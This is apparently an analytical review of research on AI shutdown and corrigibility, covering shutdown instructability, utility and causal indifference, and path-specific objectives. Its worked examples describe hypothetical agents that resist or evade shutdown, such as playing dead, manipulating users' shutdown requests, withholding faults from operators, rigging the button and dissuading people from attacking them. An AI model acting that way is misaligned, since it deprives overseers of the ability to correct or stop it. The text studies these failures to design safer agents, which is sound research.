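Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, restate this last condition as a requirement that shutting the agent down is never harmful. The formula is weaker because it only constrains the average utility. If shutdown gives one user in ten a utility of −4 and each of the others a utility of 1, then E[U_{S=0}] = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, and the agent is cautious even though shutdown harms one user in ten.

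Gunter and colleagues use a much looser notion of safety, for agents in Markov decision processes. They designate some states as safe, such as having shut down, and assume that the agent cannot leave them. They count an agent as not resisting shutdown if it reaches a safe state. They note that such an agent may resist for a while, or influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later, so it need not be obedient or ensure vigilance. A tiny change in the environment can remove even this looser property. If the change adds a state that closely resembles a safe one but that the agent can leave, the agent may go there and "play dead". When they rule this out, they prove that nearly optimal agents take at most slightly longer to shut down in a sufficiently similar environment.

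### Why the three conditions protect the human

In the proof of Proposition 6, A is the set of all situations pa^H that have positive probability and in which the human can expect to end up worse off than with shutdown.

1. In every situation in A, a vigilant human asks for shutdown, so H=0.
2. An obedient agent then stops, so S=0. Obedience describes what happens when someone sets H to 0, but where H would have been 0 anyway, setting it changes nothing. The human therefore gets exactly U_{S=0}.
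3. In every situation outside A, E[U | pa^H] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | pa^H], because that is what being outside A means.
4. Weighting each situation by its probability and adding them up gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
5. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, and so E[U] ≥ 0.

The second step implies that A is empty, though Carey and Everitt do not spell this out. A was meant to contain situations in which the human ends up worse off than with shutdown, but in those situations the human ends up exactly as well off. So when the agent is obedient and the human is vigilant, the human can recognise no situation in which they should expect to do worse than with shutdown.

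The proof uses obedience only for requests that actually occur. The same guarantee therefore holds for a weakly shutdown instructable policy, which is one that is obedient on distribution, ensures vigilance and is cautious. The intervention in the definition of obedience is not needed to keep the human safe under their present values and habits, but it becomes necessary when those might change.

### Stopping without being asked

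Shutdown instructability depends on someone watching the agent closely enough to ask at the right times, which may be impractical. The alternative is an agent that works out for itself when it should stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if, for every situation that can occur,

E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H] implies P(S=0 | pa^H) = 1.

The definition of shutdown alignment differs from that of vigilance only on the right-hand side, which requires the agent to stop whether or not anyone asks. The first two steps of the proof above show that every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned (Proposition 9). Steps 3 to 5 show that any cautious and shutdown aligned policy is beneficial (Proposition 8).

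In the chatbot example, the human's information consists of L (whether they value the conversation) and M (whether the chatbot has manipulated them). Stopping is always worth 0, so every policy is cautious. The policies differ in which of the other conditions they meet, as follows.

| Policy | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned | E[U] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
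| Respect-obey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, then do as asked | Yes | No | No | No | −1/2 |
| Manipulate-invert | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Never manipulate, always carry on | No | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Never manipulate, always stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The manipulate-invert policy is not obedient. If an intervention makes the human ask to stop, do(H=0), the chatbot always continues, so P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 0. The policy is not obedient on distribution either. Its manipulation makes the users who value the conversation ask to stop, and the chatbot then continues, so P(S≠0, H=0) = 1/2.

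This policy ensures vigilance even though the users who want to leave do not ask for shutdown. The chatbot stops for them anyway, so they get 0, the same as shutdown would have given them, and the formula does not require them to ask. The policy that manipulates users and then does as they ask fails vigilance, because users with L=0 let the chatbot continue and get −1 when they could have had 0. A chatbot can therefore interfere with every user's request and still ensure vigilance, if it makes up for the interference later.

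Theorem 10 gives circumstances in which this cannot happen, and an aligned policy must be weakly shutdown instructable. It has four conditions:

- (a) The agent does not always shut down: P(S=0) ≠ 1.
- (b) Its late decision determines whether it shuts down: P(D2=S) = 1.
- (c) It is uncertain about the human's values. If the human asks for shutdown, or is not vigilant, then as far as the agent can tell, shutdown may be the better option.
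- (d) It is cautious.

Suppose that, in a variant of the chatbot example, manipulation scrambles requests instead of reversing them, so that a manipulated user's request is a coin flip. After manipulating, the chatbot can no longer tell who wants to leave. An aligned policy has to stop for every user who does, so it has to stop for everyone. It can continue with any user only if it leaves the requests accurate and then obeys them. This argument doesn't apply to manipulate-invert in the original example, because there the chatbot can infer L from a reversed request.

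However, the formal version of (c) is stronger than the description in words. Under the formal version, if there is any chance of a request or a lapse in vigilance, shutdown may be the better option whatever the agent observes, including permission to continue. An aligned agent would then have to stop every time, which (a) rules out. Taken literally, the theorem therefore applies only where nobody ever asks for shutdown. To match the description, (c) would have to apply only to observations that can accompany a request or a lapse. When the request is all the agent observes, as in the chatbot example, the argument works with this narrower condition.

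### When the human changes their mind

Manipulate-invert serves users as well as respect-obey does, so to explain what is wrong with it we have to ask what would happen if the users wanted something else. Carey and Everitt take this test from Alex Turner, who called the property being tested "non-obstruction" and suggested that it is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems.

They formalise a change of mind as two interventions. The first, g^U, replaces the function that determines the human's utility. The second, g^H, replaces the function that determines when the human asks for shutdown. The agent's policy stays the same. A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such pairs if, after each of them,

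E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}],

so that letting the agent run is at least as good for the human as shutting it down.

No useful agent could pass this test for every possible pair. If users come to dislike a conversation they used to enjoy but still let the chatbot continue, even respect-obey will harm them. Theorem 14 is therefore restricted to vigilance-preserving interventions, which leave the human vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. By this theorem, an agent passes the test after every such intervention if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

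The proof from left to right reuses the argument for Proposition 6. Vigilance still holds after the change by assumption. Obedience still holds because do(H=0) overrides whatever rule the human now follows, and because the utility comes after S in the graph, so changing it cannot affect whether the agent stops. Steps 1 to 4 then give E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. Obedience on distribution would not be enough, because a human who follows a new rule may ask for shutdown in situations where nobody asked before, and the weaker condition does not limit what the agent does in them. For example, the chatbot with contented users and no way to end a session would fail as soon as those users began asking to leave.

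In the other direction, the proof takes a policy that lacks one of the two properties and constructs a human whom it obstructs.

- If the policy does not ensure vigilance, there are situations in which the human should ask for shutdown, does not, and the agent carries on. The new utility function makes carrying on in those situations cost α. The human is vigilant in exactly the same cases as before, and a large enough α pushes E[U] below E[U_{S=0}].
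- If the policy ensures vigilance but is disobedient, there is some situation in which the agent might ignore a request. The new human always asks for shutdown in that situation, and loses α whenever the agent ignores a request. A large enough α again makes shutdown the better option.

Since α can be as large as the proof requires, even a very rare lapse can make the overall expectation worse than shutdown. Suppose the chatbot respects and obeys 999 users in every 1,000, for an average gain of 1/2, and misleads the remaining one into staying when they should leave. If staying gives that user −500, the overall expectation is 0.999 × 0.5 − 0.001 × 500 = −0.0005, which is worse than shutdown. Carey and Everitt use the theorem to justify defining instructability so strictly.

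The same reasoning gives a less demanding standard when the human's possible loss compared with shutdown is limited. If the human's utility is never more than d below what shutdown would have given them, and lapses in vigilance and ignored requests have a total probability of p, then E[U] is at least E[U_{S=0}] − pd. With d = 1 and p = 0.001, the human loses at most 0.001 on average compared with shutdown. This bound covers only the requests people make, so anyone using it would have to re-estimate p when people's habits changed.

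Manipulate-invert fails the test badly. Suppose users no longer care about the conversation itself and only want the chatbot to do as they ask, so that U is 1 when S=H and −1 when it does not. They ask to stop in the same cases as before. Manipulate-invert does the opposite of every request:

E[U] = −1.

If the chatbot always shut down, it would please the half of users who ask to stop and displease the other half:

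E[U_{S=0}] = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0.

These are the values Carey and Everitt report, although they write the new utility as h, which would not produce them. The change preserves vigilance because the only users who would do better with shutdown are those who ask for it. Respect-obey gets 1 from the same users. Since manipulate-invert is shutdown aligned, the example proves that shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction (Proposition 15). An aligned agent serves people's current values, so they may not find out that they lack control of it until those values change.

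Non-obstruction does not require caution. The chatbot with the only record of a user's medication satisfies non-obstruction because continuing does less harm than stopping abruptly. A person can therefore be in control of an agent, in this sense, and still regret ever switching it on.

### An agent that always shuts down

An agent that always stops is a useful check on these definitions. It is obedient because it would also stop when asked. Its outcome is the same as shutdown's, and so never worse, which means vigilance and shutdown alignment both hold. If stopping is harmless, as in the chatbot example, the agent is also cautious and therefore shutdown instructable.

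By Theorem 14, this agent must also be non-obstructive, but only because the definition uses a weak inequality, E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. The agent meets this requirement because the two sides are equal whatever the human's utility function. If the inequality were strict, the agent would count as obstructive despite being obedient and ensuring vigilance, and the theorem would be false. The weak inequality appears in both Carey and Everitt's paper and Carey's thesis. It is also consistent with the proof in the thesis, where a policy fails only when E[U] < E[U_{S=0}].

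Shutdown instructability is a standard of safety and control, and a useless agent can meet it. Always shutting down is not enough to meet it, though. An agent that took over an electricity network and then switched itself off would be obedient, but the human's expected utility under shutdown, E[U_{S=0}], could be far below zero.

### Manipulation that the definition still permits

Shutdown instructability depends only on what the agent does and the consequences, unlike Soares and colleagues' ban on attempts to manipulate or deceive. Carey and Everitt consider this an advantage because people can test an agent's behaviour without access to its internals and without assuming that it maximises a utility function. However, shutdown instructability still allows several kinds of manipulation.

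An agent may influence people's moods, preferences, or instructions about anything other than shutdown, if it does enough good to compensate. In Carey and Everitt's example, the agent cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. The person is better off on balance, so a vigilant human need not ask the agent to stop. The agent might even manipulate someone into being vigilant.

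A shutdown instructable agent may also cause shutdown requests, because vigilance sets a minimum for how often the human asks but no maximum. A chatbot that frightened all its users into leaving would be shutdown instructable as long as the fright and the lost conversations did not bring the expected utility below zero. Shutdown instructability does not include Soares and colleagues' requirement that the agent have no reason to cause a press of the shutdown button.

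Withholding information is a more worrying case. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent which ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. But vigilance depends on what the human knows. Take the machine from earlier, where running is worth 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is faulty, and stopping is worth 0. Suppose the agent can see faults and the operator cannot. If one machine in ten is faulty, running is worth −0.1 on average, so a vigilant operator whom the agent keeps in the dark must stop every machine. Hiding faults then gains the agent nothing. If only one in twenty is faulty, running is worth

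0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45,

and the operator can let every machine run without any lapse in vigilance. The agent obeys, stopping is harmless, and all three conditions hold, even though the agent avoided shutdown in every faulty case by keeping quiet. Had it reported the faults, the operator would have stopped those machines and the expected utility would have been 0.95.

The guarantee is therefore that the human does no worse than with shutdown, though they may do much better if they are well informed. In his thesis, Carey lists as an open problem how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know to be vigilant.

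The guarantee also covers only the human whose utility is U. A user may ask for something that harms other people, so Carey and Everitt accept that designers will sometimes have to limit a user's control.

### If the agent knew what the human wanted, why ask?

Carey and Everitt turn their definition into an algorithm. Given any task reward R, choose the policy that maximises E[R] subject to three constraints:

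- the human is vigilant with probability 1;
- P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1;
- E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

If any policy satisfies the constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable one (Proposition 19), because the constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability.

In the earlier case, 30% of users value the conversation and the developers reward the chatbot for continuing (R = S). With no constraints, the chatbot would always continue and earn a reward of 1. Under the obedience constraint alone, it would manipulate users and earn 0.7. With the vigilance constraint as well, its best option is respect-obey, which earns 0.3 and gives users an expected utility of 0.3.

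The main objection, which Carey and Everitt raise themselves, is that the constraints on vigilance and caution contain U, the human's true utility. Nobody knows how to write U down. A designer who knew U could build an agent that maximised it directly and had little need of instructions. Corrigibility was also meant to protect people when designers get the utility function wrong, so a method that starts from the right one seems to defeat that purpose.

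Suppose the chatbot's designers wrongly believe that every user values the conversation, and put U = S into the constraints. Under this assumption, no user is ever worse off than with shutdown, so every policy appears to ensure vigilance. The algorithm then returns the policy that manipulates users and obeys their requests. The conversation continues for the 70% of users who would be better off leaving, and each of them loses 1 unit of utility. The true expected utility is −0.7. Only the obedience constraint still has any effect, because it does not involve U, but it does not prevent this harm.

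Carey and Everitt argue that designers already have methods that aim at something close to vigilance and caution without full knowledge of the human's values, though they do not claim that anyone could apply the algorithm as it stands. In their view, the definitions show what those methods need to achieve. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, developers could train the agent to explain its plans' consequences, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help detect lies. Indifference methods might remove some of the agent's motive for lying. To support caution, designers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because the definition requires vigilance with probability 1, and they leave to future work the question of which methods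 come close enough.

This is a reasonable defence of the definitions but a weaker defence of the algorithm. A standard can be useful even if nobody can compute it exactly, just as a doctor can aim at a patient's good without a formula for it. But an optimiser searches for policies that satisfy the constraints as the designers wrote them, and the example with the wrong utility shows that a mistake about U can make the vigilance constraint useless.

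Instructions would also matter more to an agent that knew U than the objection suggests. With 30% of users valuing the conversation, respect-obey and manipulate-invert both give users the highest possible expected utility, 0.3, so an agent that maximises U has no reason to prefer either. Carey and Everitt note in passing that instructability could still help with non-obstruction in such a case. It would select respect-obey, which still works if the users later want something else.

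## What changes when the agent plans as if the request were set from outside?

The constraints on vigilance and caution contain the human's true utility, which nobody knows how to write down. Indifference methods don't need it, because they keep the goal the designers gave the agent and change only how the agent's influence on the request counts towards its score. Stuart Armstrong proposed the first such method, utility indifference, in 2010. It compensates the agent for a shutdown request, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the request comes. A later method, causal indifference, scores the agent's plan twice, once with the request set to "stop" and once with it set to "continue". An agent can behave very differently under the two methods, because utility indifference conditions on the request while causal indifference intervenes on it.

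### A payment that depends on the first action

A fixed payment for shutting down goes wrong as soon as the agent's prospects change, for example when it wins a lottery. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the payment for each first action a1. Write R_N for the agent's normal reward and R_S for its shutdown reward. The agent receives R_N if nobody presses the button, and R_S + f(a1) if somebody does, where

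f(a1) = E[R_N | H=1; a1] − E[R_S | H=0; a1].

The first term gives the agent what it would have expected to get if the button had not been pressed, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause one.

The term f(a1) is fixed by the time the agent takes its second action, so it can't affect which second action is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though both expectations depend on the second action and that action depends on the agent's reward. After a press, the agent does whatever maximises R_S (Theorem 3), and we can calculate f from that.

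If p is the probability of a press after a1, the value of a1 is

(1 − p) · E[R_N | H=1; a1] + p · (E[R_S | H=0; a1] + f(a1)) = E[R_N | H=1; a1].

The agent's scores no longer depend on the probability p. In the earlier example, the default action earned 10 without a press, and preventing or causing a press each earned 9. Those are now the total scores, so the agent leaves the button alone. If a lottery win raises the values to 20 and 19, the agent still does so. By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as if it cared only about R_N and were certain that nobody would press the button.

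The agent doesn't literally hold this belief. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove a general version of the equivalence. Suppose an agent gets a constant reward c whenever some event Z happens, and nothing it does affects the probability of Z. Then any policy is worth

c · P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) · E[R | not Z],

and only the last factor depends on the policy. Such an agent will bet against Z at any odds. It knows that Z may happen, but what it wins or loses in that case makes no difference to its reward.

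Armstrong and O'Rourke's own example of a corrective reward is a robot at a concert venue. It first works at the door, giving out wristbands that mark people as old enough to drink. It then moves to the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half of the visitors are adults, and the robot judges correctly by appearance with probability two thirds. A human checks 1% of visitors and corrects any wrong decision, and the robot loses 1 for each correction. The robot can expect about 0.50 per visitor if it judges by appearance and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone one. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke add the corrective reward when the robot moves to the bar. This subtracts what the robot now expects to earn there and adds what it would have earned under its door reward. The robot then works honestly at the door and still serves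 drinks properly afterwards.

The robot has no reason to preserve this arrangement, since deleting the correction would not change its expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount, so that the correction is worth keeping.

It also matters when the reward for shutdown is calculated. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version, in which the reward equals the value the agent expects once it has reached the state with the button. An agent that would expect more value by never reaching that state still has a reason to avoid it, or to turn itself into an agent that has no button.

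### A device that presses the button when things go badly

Suppose an agent runs a project that yields a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability. Humans sometimes press the shutdown button for reasons unrelated to the project. The agent can give up 1 unit of reward to build a device that presses the button whenever the project fails.

| How the agent scores its plan | Without the device | With the device |
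|---|---|---|
| Conditioning: E[R_N \| H=1] | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Intervention: E[R_N \| do(H=1)] | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4 |

Once the device exists, an unpressed button means the project has succeeded, so conditioning on no press leaves only the successes, and an agent with utility indifference builds the device. Under the intervention, the button stays up whatever happens to the project, so the device just wastes 1.

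The agent has calculated its own utility correctly. If the project fails and the device presses the button, the compensation brings the agent's expected utility up to 9, the value of a success minus the cost of the device. But the people who wanted the project get an average of 4 instead of 5.

Soares and colleagues give the original version of this example, with a coin toss and a small arm that takes no resources to build. They point out that the good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. If the project had one chance in a million of scoring 10, the device would still raise the agent's score to 9, so the agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be stopped whenever one failed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after any failure, so that humans would press the button.

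The agent can also have the opposite incentive. If the programmers tend to press the button when the project succeeds, an unpressed button indicates failure. If they always press it when the project succeeds, the agent's score is 0. It could raise this to 4 by giving up 1 point to change the programmers' habit.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. They quote the philosopher David Lewis's complaint that such a theory promotes "an irrational policy of managing the news". The comparison is close but not exact, because the agent treats its own action as an intervention, as causal decision theory requires, and treats only the absence of a press as evidence. The agent can still benefit from making the absence of a press coincide with good news.

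Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction would avoid this problem if a press triggered it, because the correction depends on everything that happened before the switch, not just on the first action. An agent that had already seen the project fail would be compensated only for a failed project. The device would then give an average of 4, as it does under the intervention.

### Setting the request instead of conditioning on it

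Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might cure the agent of managing the news, and left the idea to future work. Causal indifference develops it. As Carey and Everitt write it, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)].

Neither term depends on how likely the request is, so the agent gains nothing by changing that likelihood. The agent also gains nothing from the device, which lowers the first term from 5 to 4 and cannot improve on a shutdown that would happen anyway.

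Unlike utility indifference, the second term gives the agent a reason to prepare for a shutdown request. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the project is worth 10, and writing a function that stops the machines on request lowers that value by 0.1. After a shutdown request, R_S is −100 if the machines keep running and 0 if everything stops.

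| | No stop function | Stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference: E[R_N \| H=1] | 10 | 9.9 |
| Causal indifference | 10 − 100 = −90 | 9.9 + 0 = 9.9 |

Under utility indifference, the agent leaves out the stop function because the compensation cancels the damage. Without the function, the compensation f is 10 + 100 = 110, so the agent still ends up with 10 after a press. By Theorem 6, it would make the same choice however little it saved by leaving out the function and however much damage the machines did. Under causal indifference, the agent writes the stop function.

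The two terms can also have different weights, q for the first and 1 − q for the second. With these numbers, the agent writes the stop function unless q exceeds about 0.999. Above that threshold, it neglects shutdown much as it would under utility indifference, though it still doesn't build the device. Equal weights can make an agent prepare too much. It would give up 50 in its normal task to avoid losing 60 after a request, even if people made such requests only once in 10,000 runs. The designer has to choose the weights, because if the weights followed the actual frequency of requests, the agent could gain by changing that frequency.

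### Ignoring one path

Causal indifference is an instance of a more general idea that Chris Olah suggested and Jessica Taylor formalised in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Their example is an agent that maximises a reward signal but ignores any effect it has on the program that computes the signal, so it has no incentive to rewrite that program. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a different formula, which treats the ignored variable as if it were independent of the agent's action and requires the designer to supply a probability distribution for it.

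Farquhar et al. extend the idea to many time steps with a path-specific objective. The designer picks a default action and works out what values the delicate part of the state would take under it. The agent then scores each candidate action as if the delicate part took those values, while everything else still responds to the action. This removes any control incentive on the delicate part (their Proposition 1). The default values can come from simulating a trusted policy, from a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, or from freezing the delicate state as it is now.

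In the simplest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. If we treat the person's position as delicate and fix it at "on the path", the short path is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. When the researchers made 10% of the agent's actions random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A chatbot trained in the same way might accidentally discourage a user from making a request and then exploit the user's silence.

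In a shutdown problem, the delicate variable is the request, H, and the designer cuts the path from D1 to H. The path from H through D2 and S to the reward remains, so the agent still has a reason to respond to a request.

Cutting the path removes the agent's motive to influence the request, but the agent may still influence it as a side effect. Farquhar et al. call a variable stable if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, and admit that stability is hard to prove. They tested a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. Path-specific training slowed this drift but did not stop it, and the recommendations did not become meaningfully less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The same could happen with shutdown requests if the most entertaining conversation also happened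 to make users forget that they wanted to leave.

### A three-sided die

Taylor, whom Carey and Everitt credit with causal indifference, builds it into an expected-utility maximiser's ordinary utility function by imitating the intervention with a rare event. In Taylor's setup, somebody secretly rolls a three-sided die.

| Roll | Probability | What happens to the button | What counts towards utility |
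|---|---|---|---|
| a | ε | A hidden mechanism holds it up | q · R_N |
| b | ε | A hidden mechanism pushes it down | (1 − q) · R_S |
| Neither | 1 − 2ε | It works normally | Nothing |

The agent can see the button but not the die. Its expected utility is

ε · (q · E[R_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[R_S | do(press)]),

which is causal indifference with weights q and 1 − q, multiplied by a constant.

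If ε is 0.001, the button works normally 99.8% of the time, and in those cases nothing the agent does affects its utility. The agent still obeys the button because seeing it go down rules out roll a, leaving roll b as the only case where its actions matter, and after roll b it should maximise R_S. By the same reasoning, it maximises R_N if the button stays up. It has no reason to push or guard the button, because the hidden mechanism overrides physical force after roll a or roll b. It does have a reason to gather resources and put off important decisions until it has seen what the button does.

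Armstrong and O'Rourke use a real event in the same way in their concert venue example. They count the robot's reward for serving drinks only for the 1% of visitors whose age a human has checked. Those visitors end up with the right wristband whatever the robot did, so the robot gains nothing at the bar by handing out wrong wristbands. It serves everyone else correctly too, because it usually can't tell who has been checked.

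### What the agent gets wrong about the button

Taylor describes two problems with this design and credits the second to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors. Both arise because the die controls the button but not the humans who might want to press it.

First, the agent will accept bad bets. Suppose humans try to press the button 10% of the time. After roll a the button stays up, so 10% of the time it doesn't match what they did. After roll b it goes down, so 90% of the time it doesn't match. If q is 1/2, the agent acts as if there were an even chance of a mismatch. Somebody then offers it a bet that pays 2 on a mismatch and costs 1 otherwise. If R_N and R_S both value money equally, the agent scores the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and accepts. With ε at 0.001, the true chance of a mismatch is also 0.001, so the agent loses almost 1 on average. Soares and colleagues had noticed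 a similar fault in Armstrong's own version of utility indifference. It solved the heavy machinery problem but made agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

The second problem is more serious. If people press a button and nothing happens, they will probably try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombing it. Suppose the normal task is worth 10, or 0 if people attack. After roll a, humans try to press the button 10% of the time, see it fail, and attack, so the task is worth an average of 9. If the agent can manipulate people into not attacking, at a loss of 0.5, the average rises to 9.5. The agent therefore manipulates them, even though the button almost never fails. Designers could tell people not to react to a broken button, but relying on this would be unwise.

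A related complaint is that the agent ignores signs that a press is coming. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and will press the button if it lands heads. The agent sees the result, then makes either a paperclip, which is worth 3 if the button is pressed, or a staple, which is worth 2 if it isn't. Any other combination is worth nothing. Making a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails would earn an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. But with equal weights, a causally indifferent agent scores a paperclip at 1.5 and a staple at 1 whichever way the coin lands, because an intervention on the button carries no information about the coin. It therefore always makes paperclips and earns an average of 1.5. Similarly, an agent that saw its operators reaching for the button would keep working as usual until they pressed it, even if winding down early could have avoided some damage.

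A path-specific objective can avoid this if the designer uses the right default. Farquhar et al. define the default values under the same background circumstances as the actual situation. If the coin has landed heads, the button would be pressed under the default action as well, so the agent scores a paperclip at 3 and a staple at 0. The request still depends on its other causes but no longer on the agent, whereas setting H from outside, as causal indifference does, removes both dependencies.

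But calculating these values requires more knowledge. Farquhar et al. note that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't determine such path-specific effects without further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulator. The agent may also misjudge people who have reacted to what it actually did. If it alarms its operators when the default action would not have, it will still plan as if they won't ask it to stop.

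### What each method needs in order to work

Carey and Everitt prove one proposition about each method. In both, R_S is a penalty of k if the agent fails to shut down and 0 if it succeeds, and the designer may make k as large as necessary. (Their printed algorithm for utility indifference adds the compensation to R_N after a request. The agent would then have no reason to stop, so they presumably mean R_S, as in Soares and colleagues' formula.)

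| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every first decision that maximises E[R_N \| H=1] ensures it | Every policy that maximises the objective ensures it, for all large enough k |
| Ability to obey | Every such first decision leaves the agent able to obey | At least one obedient policy exists |
| Requests | Under every policy, the human may or may not ask | No condition |
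| Caution | Every policy is cautious | Every policy that maximises the objective is cautious, for all large enough k |
| Result | Weakly shutdown instructable | Shutdown instructable |

The building site example shows why Propositions 16 and 17 have different conditions on obedience. Under utility indifference, the agent's best first decision is to leave out the stop function. It then can't obey, no matter what it does later, so the second condition of Proposition 16 fails. Proposition 17 requires only that some policy would have obeyed, and one such policy includes writing the stop function.

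The proof of Proposition 17 relies on making the penalty k large enough to outweigh any gain from disobedience. Suppose R_N always lies between -10 and 10, and a policy fails to stop in 1% of cases when somebody sets H to 0. With k = 3,000, that policy loses 30 on average, while it can gain at most 20 over an obedient policy through R_N. A model with finitely many policies has a smallest non-zero failure rate, so a large enough k rules out all disobedience.

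The condition on requests matters because E[R_N | H=1] is undefined if the human always asks for shutdown, and E[R_S | H=0] is undefined if they never do. Proposition 16 therefore doesn't cover an agent that can make sure nobody ever asks. Causal indifference avoids this problem because an intervention can set H to 0 even where no request would occur. For the same reason, it produces full obedience, whereas utility indifference produces obedience only to requests that actually arise.

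Both propositions assume vigilance. Carey and Everitt's bridging assumption is that if the agent doesn't care whether the human asks for shutdown, the human will ask when they should. The methods ensure only that the agent obeys. An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the human informed. If reporting a fault takes any effort, and the report's only effect is to make a request more likely, the agent scores higher by saying nothing.

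### An agent that manipulates for another reason

Carey and Everitt also give an example in which the bridging assumption fails. We can adapt it to the chatbot. Half of the users want to leave (L=0) and half want to stay (L=1). Without manipulation, each user asks for what they want. Manipulation works on half of the users (W=1), and a user on whom it works never asks to stop. The rewards are

- R_N = γ · D1 + S, where D1 = 1 if the chatbot manipulates and γ is any positive number;
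- R_S = −βS, where β is also positive.

The chatbot therefore earns γ directly for manipulating. The reason could be that flattery sells subscriptions.

After the request, both methods lead the chatbot to do as the user asks. Before the request, under utility indifference, E[R_N | H=1] is γ + 1 with manipulation and 1 without, so the chatbot manipulates. Causal indifference gives the same two scores, because an obedient chatbot loses nothing under do(H=0). (Carey and Everitt report a score of γ + 1 + β, but R_S is never above zero.) The chatbot manipulates to gain γ, along a path that neither method blocks, and the change in the request is a side effect. Even a tiny γ is enough, since the chatbot is otherwise indifferent to manipulating under both methods.

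The harm to users is less clear from the example as printed. In Carey's thesis, the formula for the request is H = L ∧ (D1 ∨ W), under which manipulated users would ask for exactly what they want. To match the description, the "and" and the "or" have to change places, which gives H = L ∨ (D1 ∧ W). The human's utility is S(3L − 4). With manipulation, the four equally likely cases are:

| L | W | H | S | U as printed | U if staying is worth 3/2 when L=1 |
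|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3/2 |
| Average | | | | −3/2 | −1/4 |

Carey and Everitt state an expected utility of −1/4, but their formula gives −3/2. The formula also assigns the conversation a utility of −1 for the users who supposedly want it, so those users would fail to be vigilant even if the chatbot didn't manipulate them. The stated figure would be correct if staying were worth 3/2 to them, as in the last column. Manipulation lowers the users' average utility by 1 in both versions, from −1/2 to −3/2 under the formula and from 3/4 to −1/4 if staying is worth 3/2.

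With the corrected utility, the example works as Carey and Everitt intended. The chatbot obeys every request and has no incentive to control any of them, yet its users would be better off if it always shut down. Designers who knew about γ could remove it from the reward. If they didn't know about it, they would need to constrain what happens to the request as well as the agent's reasons for affecting it. A vigilance constraint does this, and it brings back the human's utility.

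## Does it matter whether the button or the wish to press it is intervened on?

Causal indifference sets the shutdown request from outside. But several events lie between a person's preferences and a stopped machine, and the designer has to choose which of them to set:

preferences → wish to press → attempt → button → shutdown.

The request, H, covers the wish and the attempt, and the button signal, B, carries it to the agent.

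Setting either the button or the wish to press it cuts that variable off from everything earlier in the chain, so the agent can't gain by influencing earlier events. It still has a reason to control later events, because they respond to its actions and affect its score. If the designer sets the button, the agent has a reason to control whether a press stops it, but not whether anyone can reach the button. If the designer sets the wish, the agent also has a reason to control whether a person who wants to press the button can do so.

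### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) sets the button. It uses the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, in which the agent acts, sees whether the button has gone down, and acts again. Inside the agent are two subagents. One cares about the normal task, with utility u1, and the other about shutdown, with utility u2. They maximise

- first subagent: E[u1 | do(unpressed), observations]
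- second subagent: E[u2 | do(pressed), observations].

Both subagents must agree on each action, or the agent takes a default action. Causal indifference adds two similar expectations together, so a large gain on the task can outweigh a loss on shutdown. With subagents, the second one can veto such a trade. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents can negotiate binding contracts and that the default is not the best outcome for either of them.

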